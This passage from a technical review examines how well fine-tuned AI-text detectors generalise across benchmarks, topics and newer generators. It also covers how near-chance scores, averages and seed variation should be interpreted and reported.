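Shen and colleagues also tested the RoBERTa detectors they had trained on four benchmarks, running each on the three it wasn't trained on. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the TPR at 1% FPR. The diagonal shows the in-distribution scores.

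| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs (base) | 1.000 / 99.9% | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
| MAGE (large) | 0.931 / 52.9% | 0.982 / 80.1% | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
| FAID (base) | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | 0.997 / 92.4% | 0.828 / 37.5% |
| MIRAGE (large) | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | 0.976 / 78.4% |

The IntelLabs detector's AUROC drops the most, from a perfect score on peer reviews to 0.533 on MAGE, which is little better than chance. It was trained only on peer reviews, with the machine-written ones coming from three 2024 models, while MAGE mixes many kinds of text from older generators.

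The test benchmark seems to matter at least as much as the training benchmark. Every detector does well on IntelLabs, but none of those trained on other benchmarks does well on MAGE, where even the 2019 classifier ranks texts better than they do. More training text doesn't guarantee better transfer either. The MIRAGE detector was trained on only 1,000 texts, yet it catches 89.1% of the machine-written peer reviews, against 52.9% for the detector trained on the far larger MAGE corpus. The definition of machine-written text also differs between benchmarks. Much of MIRAGE is human text that a model polished or rewrote, and the FAID scores here count mixed texts as machine-written, so a detector trained on fully generated reviews is tested on a definition that its training didn't cover.

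On FAID, the MIRAGE detector ranks a machine text above a human one 92% of the time (an AUROC of 0.92) but catches only 4.2% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. These results can both occur when a small share of human texts get the highest scores. Suppose there are 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts, and 50 of the human texts score above every machine text. If the machine texts score higher in 96.8% of comparisons with the other 950 human texts, the AUROC is $0.95 \times 0.968 = 0.92$. But a 1% false-positive rate allows only 10 flagged human texts, so the threshold has to fall among the top 50 scores, and the detector catches no machine texts. If 42 machine texts scored above that threshold, the detector would catch 4.2%.

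A detector that catches 4.2% of machine texts at 1% FPR can have an AUROC as high as 0.99, because AUROC averages over all false-positive rates and those below 1% contribute almost nothing. The two measures can also rank two detectors in opposite orders. On FAID, the IntelLabs detector has a much lower AUROC than the MIRAGE detector (0.785) but catches eight times as many machine texts at 1% FPR.

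Detectors sometimes work well on a benchmark they weren't trained on. When Shen and colleagues ran the MAGE detector on HC3, it caught an average of 89.6% of ChatGPT's answers at 1% FPR, a higher share than it caught on MAGE itself. But HC3 is an easy test, and it is more similar to MAGE than it appears, since both include answers from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum.

Merging benchmarks for training improved detection only in some cases. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three benchmarks at a time and tested them on the fourth, after removing any training text that shared a run of 30 tokens with a test text. On MIRAGE, the best merged detector reached an AUROC of 0.868, up from 0.828 for the best single-benchmark detector. The best merged detectors reached only 0.610 on MAGE and 0.828 on FAID, where the detector trained on MIRAGE alone reached 0.920.

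### New topics with the same generators

Shen and colleagues isolated the effect of topic by training RoBERTa-large on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and testing it on the tenth, repeating this for all ten. The pool of generators stayed the same. AUROC averaged 0.934 and TPR at 1% FPR averaged 58.8%, down from 0.982 and 80.1% when every topic was in the training set. The detector caught 86.6% of machine texts on a Reddit debating forum but only 27.4% on BBC news. Each test used at most 500 human texts, so the 1% threshold depends on about five of them, and they ran the experiment only once.

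These TPR figures assume that someone has reset the threshold using human texts from the new topic. Without that adjustment, the results are much worse. Over the ten tests, 3,019 of 5,000 human texts (60.4%) scored 0.95 or higher, which means the detector classified them as machine-written with near certainty. Of all texts, 99.4% scored either at least 0.95 or at most 0.05. Only 69% of those classifications were right, and nearly all the errors were human texts classified as machine-written.

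The AUROC can stay above 0.9 because most machine texts score even closer to 1 than the human texts do. The same thing happened when Shen and colleagues tested their full MAGE detector on four unfamiliar datasets containing GPT-4 text. AUROC was 0.969, but balanced accuracy was only 76.0%.

Human writing also changes over time, with similar results. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) imagined that language models had become common after 2010, so that only earlier human writing was safe to train on. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on single sentences from scientific abstracts of that earlier period. The detector wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020, all written before ChatGPT existed. Developers today face the same problem with writing from after 2022, because they can't easily verify that a person wrote it.

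### Four encoders on HC3 and ELI5

Shen and colleagues tested only RoBERTa. The main evidence comparing encoders comes from Baidya and colleagues, who tested each detector trained on HC3 on ELI5, and each detector trained on ELI5 on HC3. The generator differs between the two datasets, with ChatGPT used for HC3 and Mistral-7B for ELI5. The topics differ less, because most of HC3 comes from the same forum as ELI5.

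| Detector | HC3 to ELI5: AUROC | Accuracy | ELI5 to HC3: AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.974 | 79.7% | 0.966 | 90.5% |
| ELECTRA | 0.960 | 84.9% | 0.932 | 87.9% |
| DistilBERT | 0.958 | 88.4% | 0.931 | 87.0% |
| BERT | 0.949 | 84.0% | 0.908 | 85.5% |
| XGBoost on text features | 0.863 | 72.5% | 0.904 | 72.8% |
| Convolutional network | 0.830 | 71.2% | 0.843 | 68.7% |

On text unlike their training data, the pretrained encoders do much better than the convolutional network and XGBoost, an advantage they did not have on text from the same dataset. The phrases and punctuation habits that helped the convolutional network and XGBoost within one dataset seem to be much less useful in another.

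RoBERTa had the best AUROC in both directions, but the lowest accuracy of these four encoders when trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5. Its errors were again almost all false alarms, and it flagged an estimated 40% of the human answers as AI-written. The simpler detectors tended to miss machine answers instead, giving them an average score of only about 0.5. An institution that cares most about avoiding false accusations might therefore prefer a simpler detector with a lower AUROC, unless it can reset RoBERTa's threshold.

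Baidya and colleagues then tested the HC3 detectors on text from another set of generators. Five small open models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, each wrote 200 answers to questions from each dataset. On HC3 questions, RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993 for all five models. On ELI5 questions, it fell as low as 0.858, for answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. ELECTRA did better on ELI5, at 0.910 to 0.968, which fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that ELECTRA often did best on unfamiliar topics.

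Baidya and colleagues conclude that topic is the main obstacle and that detectors cope fairly well with new generators. RoBERTa's results support this, and so does DeBERTa's collapse to near chance on ELI5 with every generator. BERT's results don't:

| Generator | BERT's AUROC on HC3 questions | On ELI5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.917 | 0.876 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.969 | 0.973 |

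Changing the dataset shifted BERT's score by at most 0.041, while changing the generator shifted it by up to 0.097. Because the two datasets come from the same forum, some of the apparent topic effect may come from differences in how they were compiled.

### Newer models from the same companies

A detector's developers may control which topics it handles, but they can't stop AI companies from releasing new models. In *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a University of Waterloo thesis, David (2026) measured how well RoBERTa-base detectors transfer from one model to its successors. He trained a separate detector for each of four OpenAI models, using news, scientific articles and stories, and tested each detector on text from all four models. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR, averaged over ten random seeds.

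| Trained on | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

The detector trained on GPT-3.5 text catches nearly all GPT-4o texts, just over half of GPT-4.1 texts, and about a fifth of o4-mini texts. Release dates are only a rough guide to how well a detector works on another model's text. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came out in the same month, but the detector trained on GPT-4.1 text misses a quarter of o4-mini texts.

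David concludes that detectors trained on newer models transfer better to older ones than the other way round. That is true of the OpenAI models, but his results for the Anthropic models show the opposite. The detector trained on Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) catches 58% of texts by Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025), while the one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet catches 48% of texts by Claude 3 Opus. The other two pairs that include Opus show the same pattern. The training sets also differed in size, with about 4,000 texts per domain for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but only 667 for GPT-4.1 and 800 for o4-mini, so part of the asymmetry may be due to training set size rather than the models' age.

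The newest generators in David's tests are from the spring of 2025. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) includes generators released as late as August 2026. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, nine of them released in 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in one scientific journal between 2009 and 2018. Every version rewrote the same abstracts, so the topics stayed fixed. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, repeated each experiment on ten random splits, and set every threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of human abstracts.

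Detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on had a median TPR of 99.9%. The more realistic test used detectors trained only on earlier versions from the same company. These still caught at least 85% of rewrites by 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors in the study, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 (August 2025) and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer (August 2026), the first model in Meta's Muse family with downloadable weights.

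Detection failed abruptly. Detectors trained on earlier models still easily caught eight of the nine models from 2026, but then failed on a single release. Detectors trained on any of the three versions of GPT-5.6 (June 2026) also failed on an older model, catching at most 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-4.

Differences in vocabulary explain much of the pattern. For each pair of versions, Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each word appeared in the rewrites, using a measure that runs from 0 for identical word frequencies to 1 for no words in common. Detection transferred less well between versions whose word frequencies differed more (a rank correlation of −0.85 over 253 pairs). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their nearest predecessors. The performance of a detector that used only word frequencies, with no neural network, also dropped sharply at the same points.

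Baidya and colleagues had found the opposite tendency. The generators whose text was closest to ChatGPT's, as measured by DeBERTa's internal vectors, were the hardest to detect. But they tested only five generators, and most of their correlations were not statistically significant. The larger study deserves more weight, although it covers one journal and one way of prompting a rewrite.

Two other studies from 2026 also found that detectors had trouble with text from unfamiliar models. Ren and colleagues trained DistilBERT on sentences by Llama 3.3, and it caught only 55% of sentences by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They also tested the commercial detector Pangram when GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. Pangram labelled 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, and did much better after an update in May. Pangram's makers had reported at the time that it caught 99.5%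 of GPT-5.4's text. Differences in prompts or text length may explain the gap.

*Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) tested detectors on unfamiliar text by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Two trained systems, DeTeCtive and SeqXGPT, stayed below 62% accuracy on all three. The paper's own detector, which uses the transitions between sentences, reached 89% on Claude and 92% on Gemini but did poorly on GPT-5, even after its developers added GPT-5 text to the training data. GPT-5 text can be detected, since Nakajima and Mizuno's plain RoBERTa caught almost all rewrites by the GPT-5 versions it was trained on. The difficulty probably comes from the paper's detector relying on sentence transitions.

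### Adapting a detector to new text

Shen and colleagues tried to improve detection on new topics using very few labelled examples. They froze RoBERTa-large and added small trainable layers with about 2.6 million weights, 0.7% of the full model. They used the familiar topics to look for starting weights from which three small training steps on a handful of texts would produce a good detector for any one topic. They then ran those three steps on ten human and ten machine texts from the new topic.

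The adapted detector was only slightly better than the original. On the ten MAGE topics, the average TPR at 1% FPR rose from 58.8% to 62.5%, and it fell on three of them. Combining the two detectors worked better. If $p_v$ is the original detector's score and $p_a$ the adapted one's, the combined score is

$$\hat p = w\,p_v + (1-w)\,p_a, \qquad w = 2\,|p_v - 0.5|.$$

This raised the average TPR to 69.0%, recovering about half of what the detector lost on new topics. Shen and colleagues report an improvement on all ten topics, which is true for AUROC, but the TPR on ELI5 fell from 66.2% to 63.6%.

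However, the combination doesn't fix the original detector's confident misclassifications of human text. The formula gives that detector the most weight when it is most confident, which is where it made its worst mistakes. If it scored a human text at 0.95, its weight $w$ is 0.9, so the combined score is at least 0.855 even if the adapted detector scores the text at 0. All 3,019 human texts would still be flagged at a threshold of 0.5. The adapted detector mostly changes the ranking of texts with scores near the top of the scale, which helps only if someone then sets a new threshold using human texts from that topic.

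It is also unclear how much the labelled examples contribute. When Shen and colleagues adapted the MAGE detector to HC3, the average TPR was 87.3% with either five or fifty examples per class. They infer that the gain comes mainly from the starting weights, but they don't report a test with no examples, which would settle this. Ordinary fine-tuning on more labelled text helped far more. After Shen and colleagues trained their FAID detector further on the validation texts that come with the exam essays, its accuracy on the essays rose from 72.7% to 91.5%.

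Ren and colleagues adapted their detectors without new labels. Their method trains on known machine texts and an unlabelled mixture of the texts to be judged, and estimates what share of the mixture is machine-written. In the experiment on changes in human writing over time, it correctly classified 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% of those from 2020. It needs a large batch of texts, so it might suit a conference with thousands of submissions but not a teacher with one essay.

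The obvious remedy for a new generator is to retrain on its output, but covering many generators at once involves a trade-off between missed rewrites and false alarms. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one detector on a mixture of all 23 versions. It flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although the training data included some. They also ran 23 separate detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did. Together, these detectors caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. With stricter thresholds that brought false alarms back to about 1%, they missed one in six rewrites.

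David found a similar problem at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%. A DeBERTa detector trained on all four OpenAI models caught an average of 72.9% of GPT-4o's texts, and adding the four Anthropic models to its training data lowered this to 38.0%. The 38.0% is an average of 8%, 16% and 90% from three random seeds, so three runs are too few to tell how much of the drop came from the extra models.

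## Reporting per-dataset variation and near-chance results

Detectors' performance on unfamiliar text varies so much between datasets that two accurate summaries of the same results can favour different encoders. Scores near 50% are also easy to misread, because they can come from guessing, a badly placed threshold in a detector that ranks texts well, an imbalanced test set, or a software fault.

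### Averages over different kinds of text

*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* trains BERT and RoBERTa detectors on HC3 Plus, then tests them on five kinds of English text from M4 without changing their thresholds. RoBERTa had a slightly higher balanced accuracy than BERT on held-out questions and answers from HC3 Plus (99.5% against 98.3%), but BERT had the higher average on M4. The last column gives BERT's lead in balanced accuracy, in percentage points.

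| Text in M4 | BERT: human flagged / machine caught | Balanced accuracy | RoBERTa: human flagged / machine caught | Balanced accuracy | BERT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9.9% / 84.7% | 87.4% | 51.6% / 89.3% | 68.9% | +18.5 |
| WikiHow | 6.6% / 68.1% | 80.7% | 49.2% / 79.3% | 65.0% | +15.7 |
| Reddit | 0.9% / 72.4% | 85.8% | 46.1% / 93.8% | 73.8% | +12.0 |
| Scientific abstracts | 41.5% / 80.2% | 69.4% | 0.0% / 84.6% | 92.3% | −22.9 |
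| Peer reviews | 0.0% / 49.8% | 74.9% | 0.7% / 79.3% | 89.3% | −14.4 |
| Average | 11.8% / 71.0% | 79.6% | 29.5% / 85.3% | 77.9% | +1.8 |

BERT's average is 1.8 points higher, but the two detectors aren't that close on any single kind of text. The five leads have a standard deviation of 19.0 points, so the standard error of their mean is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{19.0}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 8.5$$

With only five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way, from about −22 to +25 points. This is only a rough guide to how the lead might change on other texts, because the five kinds of text are not a random sample of all writing. Still, the interval is too wide to justify calling either encoder better.

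The results support the narrower claims that, at these thresholds, BERT did better on the three kinds of web text and RoBERTa did better on the two kinds of academic text. The test included 2,996 human and 18,000 machine abstracts, so the sampling error in BERT's balanced accuracy on abstracts is about half a point, far too little to explain a gap of 22.9 points.

The average also depends on how many categories of each type the benchmark includes. BERT leads by an average of 15.4 points on web categories and trails by an average of 18.7 on academic ones. If M4 had two web categories and three academic ones with the same average gaps, RoBERTa would lead by 5 points overall.

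The choice of formula matters too. The published error rates and text counts are enough to calculate two other summaries of the same verdicts:

| Summary | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five balanced accuracies | 79.6% | 77.9% |
| Balanced accuracy over all texts together | 80.6% | 75.7% |
| Accuracy over all texts together | 76.9% | 83.0% |

RoBERTa has the highest plain accuracy because 84% of the texts are machine-written and it detects more of them. It also flagged about half of the human web texts, which would matter more to someone worried about false accusations, but none of the three summaries shows this.

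The paper's preferred combination, DeBERTa with handcrafted features, has the same problem. It beats BERT with the same features by 0.5 points on average, with a standard error of 5.2, and is ahead on only two of the five kinds of text. Results by generator vary even more. BERT with features caught 98.2% of ChatGPT's texts but 12.8% of LLaMA's, while DeBERTa with features caught 99.9% and 95.2%. DeBERTa also flagged 31% of the human texts, against 7% for BERT. M4's LLaMA texts are all peer reviews and its Dolly2 texts are all from WikiHow, so a low score on either generator's text may reflect the kind of text as much as the generator.

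Averages can support a conclusion when the differences are consistent. When Shen and colleagues adapted their RoBERTa detector to ten new topics, TPR at 1% FPR rose by an average of 3.7 points, with a standard error of 3.3, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Combining the original and adapted detectors gave an average gain of 10.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. This gain appeared on nine of the ten topics and is much less likely to be due to chance.

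### Differences between training runs

Retraining the same encoder with a different random seed also changes its scores, and scores that are stable on familiar text can vary more on unfamiliar text. *Feature-Augmented Transformers* retrained DeBERTa with features using five seeds, and the standard deviation of balanced accuracy was 0.04 points on questions and answers from HC3 Plus and 1.04 points on M4. In Shen and colleagues' FAID results, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on familiar text and 0.8 to 1.5 points when the topic, the generator or both were new.

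If BERT and RoBERTa vary as much as this DeBERTa detector does on M4, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of $1.04 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.5$ points. Variation between runs could then produce a gap of almost 3 points, so BERT's average lead of 1.8 points could be due to chance even if the choice of texts didn't matter. Five runs of each encoder would reduce the gap that chance could produce to about 1.5 points.

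Balanced accuracy also hides some of the variation between runs. Over the same five runs on M4, the standard deviation was 4.6 points for the share of human texts labelled correctly and 2.9 points for the share of machine texts. Balanced accuracy varied much less because runs that flagged fewer human texts also tended to catch fewer machine texts, so the two errors offset each other. A school using one of these detectors would notice the change in false accusations even though balanced accuracy barely changed.

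The paper's abstract reports 85.9% balanced accuracy on M4, which comes from a single run and is calculated over all the texts together. The average over five runs and five kinds of text is 83.2%.

TPR at 1% FPR is often the least stable measure. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports a balanced accuracy of 92.2% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points over five seeds on part of RAID, and concludes that its gains don't depend on a favorable seed. Yet three runs of one version of that detector spanned almost 11 points in TPR at 1% FPR. AUROC varied somewhat more than balanced accuracy, by 1.2 points, which the paper attributes to differences in how well the probabilities are calibrated. Calibration can't be the reason, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

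Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, found a more extreme case in Kazakh detectors. He fine-tuned mDeBERTa, the multilingual version of DeBERTa-v3, three times and set each threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of human passages. The three detectors caught from 89.3% to 99.8% of machine passages from familiar generators. When he added texts in altered scripts to the training data, the range widened to 32.4% to 99.7%. The highest-scoring human passages and many machine passages all scored just below 1, so a tiny shift in the threshold could make a detector miss thousands of machine texts in every ten thousand. Averaging the three detectors' scores gave a detection rate of 98.8% without the altered texts in training and 99.7% with them.

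### Sampling error

A program that guesses at random will rarely score exactly 50%. If a test has $n$ texts, half of them human, 95% of such guesses will fall within this margin of 50%:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

The table gives the resulting ranges, along with the corresponding ranges for AUROC.

| Test texts | Accuracy from guessing | AUROC from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 43.1% to 56.9% | 0.42 to 0.58 |
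| 400 | 45.1% to 54.9% | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 2,000 | 47.8% to 52.2% | 0.47 to 0.53 |

An accuracy of 55% is consistent with guessing on 200 texts but not on 2,000. A score inside the range expected from guessing doesn't prove that the detector is guessing. A detector with a true accuracy of 55% would score inside the 200-text range about 70% of the time, so only a large test can show that a detector has almost no signal.

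When the classes are unequal, most of the sampling error in balanced accuracy comes from the smaller one. With 100 human and 1,900 machine texts, the margin of error is 5 points, more than twice the margin with 1,000 of each.

For scores without a simple error formula, researchers can use a bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the test texts. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) describes a good procedure. It draws documents at random, with replacement, from the human and machine texts separately, keeping the original number of each. It recalculates every detector's scores on that sample, repeats this 2,000 times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval. Every detector is scored on the same samples, so none gets an advantage from drawing easier texts.

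These intervals treat the detector as fixed, so they leave out the variation between seeds. Many published intervals also treat the threshold as fixed. Ozaman set his thresholds on 391 human passages and estimated that a threshold meant to flag 1% would flag between 0.4% and 2.6%, depending on which passages he drew.

His mDeBERTa detector caught 40 of 85 passages by KazLLM, a Kazakh language model. The 95% interval for the detection rate is 36% to 58% if it accounts only for sampling error in those 85 passages. When he also redrew the human passages and reset the threshold each time, the interval widened to 5% to 80%. The narrower interval would mislead anyone planning to set a new threshold with a similar amount of human text.

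### What can produce a near-chance score

The accuracies below are all between 50% and 58%, but the detectors behave very differently. Some of the error rates are calculated from other published scores.

| Detector and test | Accuracy | AUROC | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on HC3, full ELI5 test | 57.3% | 0.876 | 85% | 100% |
| The same detector, 400 ELI5 texts | about 57% | 0.525 | about 85% | 100% |
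| DeBERTa-v3 without fine-tuning | 50.0% | – | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa trained on HC3 Plus, AI-Text-Detection-Pile | 52.7% | 0.807 | 60% | 90% |

#### A badly placed threshold

When Baidya and colleagues tested their HC3-trained DeBERTa detector on ELI5, it labelled only 57.3% of the texts correctly at a threshold of 0.5. Its false-positive rate follows from two other facts. Half the test texts were human, and the machine texts had an average score of 0.9997, so at most 6 in 10,000 of them can have scored below 0.5. The true-positive rate was therefore almost exactly 100%, which gives

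$$0.573 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1.00 + (1-\text{FPR})\big), \qquad \text{FPR} \approx 0.85$$

The detector flagged about 2,440 of the 2,858 human answers as AI-written. Its AUROC was 0.876, so it still scored the machine text higher in most pairs of one human and one machine text.

AUROC also guarantees a minimum for what a better threshold could achieve:

$$\text{best balanced accuracy} \;\geq\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{2}}$$

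This holds because a limit on the best balanced accuracy also limits how far the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate, and therefore limits the area under the curve. For an AUROC of 0.876, some threshold must give a balanced accuracy of at least 75%. That threshold would be very close to 1, and finding it requires labelled texts similar to those in the test.

Baidya and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting on HC3's formal style. But the two datasets share a lot of Reddit text, so DeBERTa's short training run is at least as plausible a cause.

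A threshold can also fail when only the length of the text changes. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of human texts that were 200 tokens long, then applied them to texts of 10 tokens. Binoculars flagged 29% of the shorter human texts, while a detector based on plain log-likelihood flagged 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average share of human texts flagged back to 5% for both detectors.

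#### No useful ranking

Baidya and colleagues also tested the same DeBERTa detector on 200 human and 200 machine answers from ELI5, before using those texts in a rewriting experiment. Its AUROC was 0.525, within the range expected from guessing on 400 texts. But sampling error can't explain the drop from 0.876, since the standard error for a test this size is at most about 0.03.

The average scores hardly changed, at 0.852 for human texts and 0.9999 for machine texts. About 15% of the human texts must still have scored well below the machine texts. The change happened among the other 85%, whose scores were extremely close to 1. The detector ranked machine texts above these human texts in about 85% of pairs on the full test, but in only about 44% on the smaller test.

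Baidya and colleagues don't explain the gap. They note that results on the smaller sets differ from the full tests, and they call DeBERTa's weakness on ELI5 a structural limitation. Another possible explanation is that the scores were rounded. A 16-bit number can't represent anything between about 0.9995 and 1, so saving the scores in that format would turn many different scores into ties. If all the pairs near 1 were tied, AUROC would be about 0.57, which is within sampling error of 0.525. Someone with the original scores could check this quickly. Until then, the smaller test is weak evidence that DeBERTa has no signal on ELI5. Its AUROCs of 0.499 to 0.607 on ELI5 with five other generators are also weak evidence, because those tests used only 200 machine texts each too.

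Ozaman found clearer cases of a missing signal. A ready-made RoBERTa detector trained on HC3, which is not in Kazakh, had an AUROC of 0.499 on Kazakh text (95% interval 0.476 to 0.519). Binoculars had about the same AUROC with Qwen3-4B language models, 0.509, but reached 0.931 on the same texts with Gemma-4-E2B models. So the texts did have detectable differences, but the Qwen version's scores didn't reflect them.

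#### The same label for every text

Rehman and Islam (2026), in *DeBERTa-Sentinel*, tested the small version of DeBERTa-v3 before any fine-tuning. It labelled all the texts as machine-written, so on a balanced test it had 50% accuracy, 100% recall and 50% precision. Its F1 was

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 0.667$$

On a balanced test, a program that labels every text machine-written has 50% accuracy and an F1 of 0.67. That F1 is higher than the 0.491 that Rehman and Islam got from random guessing, though neither program can tell human from machine text. A program that labels every text human also has 50% accuracy, but its F1 is 0. A useless detector can therefore get a higher F1 just by always answering "machine".

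Rehman and Islam conclude that DeBERTa's pretraining alone isn't enough for detection. This is true in that the output layer needs training, but their test doesn't measure what the encoder has learned. The new layer starts with random weights, so its predictions would be arbitrary even if the encoder's summary vector were perfect.

A fairer test freezes the pretrained network and trains only a simple classifier on its vectors. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) did this with text from unfamiliar generators and got a score of 0.752, compared with 0.831 for full fine-tuning and 0.5 for chance. With about 25 labelled examples per class, a classifier on frozen vectors reached 0.893. The pretrained network already contained much of the information needed for detection, but an untrained output layer can't use it.

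#### Unequal classes

The RoBERTa detector trained on HC3 Plus labelled 52.7% of AI-Text-Detection-Pile correctly. This collection has 1,028,144 human texts and 363,867 machine texts, so the baseline for plain accuracy is the 73.9% a program would get by labelling every text human, rather than 50%.

The detector's errors can be recovered from its accuracy and its F1 of 0.498. It made about 658,800 errors in total. If $TP$ is the number of machine texts it caught and $E$ the number of errors, then

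$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + E}, \qquad TP \approx 326{,}800$$

It therefore caught 90% of the machine texts. Subtracting the machine texts it missed from its total errors leaves about 621,800 human texts wrongly flagged, or 60% of the human texts. Its balanced accuracy was 64.7%.

With the same error rates, its accuracy would have been 64.7% on equal classes and 76.7% if the proportions of human and machine texts had been reversed. The class sizes are only part of the problem. With an AUROC of 0.807, some threshold must give a balanced accuracy of at least 69%, so the threshold used also lowered its balanced accuracy by a few points.

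Plain accuracy also exaggerates BERT's advantage on this collection. BERT caught 62% of the machine texts and flagged 11% of the human ones. Its lead over RoBERTa is 29.5 points in accuracy but only 11 points in balanced accuracy.

#### Faulty code or wrong labels

Some near-chance scores come from mistakes in the experiment, such as the reloading fault that lowered DeBERTa's AUROC to about 0.50. Comparing a few scores before saving and after reloading would reveal a fault like this.

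Baidya and colleagues also used the chat model Llama-2-13B as a detector, asking it a yes-or-no question about each text and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. The model was biased towards "no" whatever the text, and the first version of the test gave AUROCs from 0.363 to 0.705. They then reversed the question, so that "no" meant machine-written, and subtracted the model's average bias. AUROC rose to about 0.81 on both datasets. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the scores, so the improvement must have come from the new question or from other changes.

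An AUROC far below 0.5 means the detector is ranking texts backwards rather than guessing. Swapped labels, for example, turn 0.9 into 0.1. In Ozaman's tests, the ready-made detector TMR RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.292 on Kazakh and flagged 81% of human passages but only 52% of machine passages. Reversing its ranking would give 0.708 on this dataset, but there is no reason to expect that to work on another language, where the detector may rank texts correctly.

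Baidya and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.363 to 0.540 for Mistral-7B on answers it wrote, and conclude that a model can't reliably detect its own output. Given the trouble with Llama-2, they would need to rule out a reversed or badly worded question before drawing that conclusion.

Wrong labels can also lower scores. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) reports that two ready-made versions of DetectRL, another public benchmark, label 33% of the human texts as machine-written. If a test had equal numbers of human and machine texts and mislabelled a third of the human texts this way, a perfect detector would get an AUROC of only 0.875.

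### Why a detector at chance can't measure rewriting

Researchers often test whether rewriting helps machine text escape detection by comparing a detector's scores before and after. This works only if the detector can tell the original machine texts from human ones. If its AUROC on the originals is already 0.5, there is no signal for rewriting to remove, which is called a floor effect.

On the 400 ELI5 texts, DeBERTa's AUROC was 0.525 before rewriting, 0.594 after a light rewrite and 0.589 after a heavier one. Baidya and colleagues conclude that rewriting left its weakness on ELI5 unaffected. That is a fair description, but we can't infer from the scores that DeBERTa resists rewriting. A rise to 0.8 would probably have meant that DeBERTa had picked up traces of the rewriting model.

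DeBERTa's detection rate is also a poor measure of robustness, because the model flagged about 85% of human texts, along with 100% of the original machine texts and 91.5% of those that were heavily rewritten. BERT gives a more useful result on the same task, because its AUROC of 0.953 on the original texts was high enough for a drop after rewriting to show.

The same problem affects TPR at 1% FPR. None of five ready-made detectors caught more than 1.3% of machine passages after Ozaman reset their thresholds for Kazakh. If rewriting lowered that rate to 0.5%, we would learn almost nothing about how well the rewriting worked. Researchers should leave such detectors out of any average that measures the effect of rewriting and report them separately.

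### What to report

Ozaman's mDeBERTa results can be arranged into a good example of a results table. The scores are for the average of three training runs, and the brackets contain 95% intervals that account for uncertainty in the threshold. KazLLM and Sherkala are Kazakh language models that were absent from the training data. The last two rows show the same machine passages before and after Ozaman replaced 10% of eligible Cyrillic letters with Latin look-alikes.

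| Test texts | Human | Machine | Threshold | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar generators | 1,530 | 1,274 | 0.5 | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Familiar generators | 1,530 | 1,274 | calibrated | 0.8% (0.1–3.7%) | 98.8% |
| KazLLM | 1,530 | 85 | calibrated | 0.8% (0.1–3.7%) | 47.1% (4.7–80.0%) |
| Sherkala | 1,530 | 75 | calibrated | 0.8% (0.1–3.7%) | 62.7% (9.3–84.0%) |
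| Before letter swaps | – | 409 | calibrated | – | 99.0% |
| After letter swaps | – | 409 | calibrated | – | 63.3% |

The calibrated threshold was set to flag 1% of 391 human passages that Ozaman kept out of both training and testing. AUROC on familiar generators was 0.998 (0.996–0.999), but that figure alone does not show the false alarms at the 0.5 threshold or the trouble with KazLLM.

A table like this, with a few lines of explanation, can cover everything a reader needs to judge a comparison:

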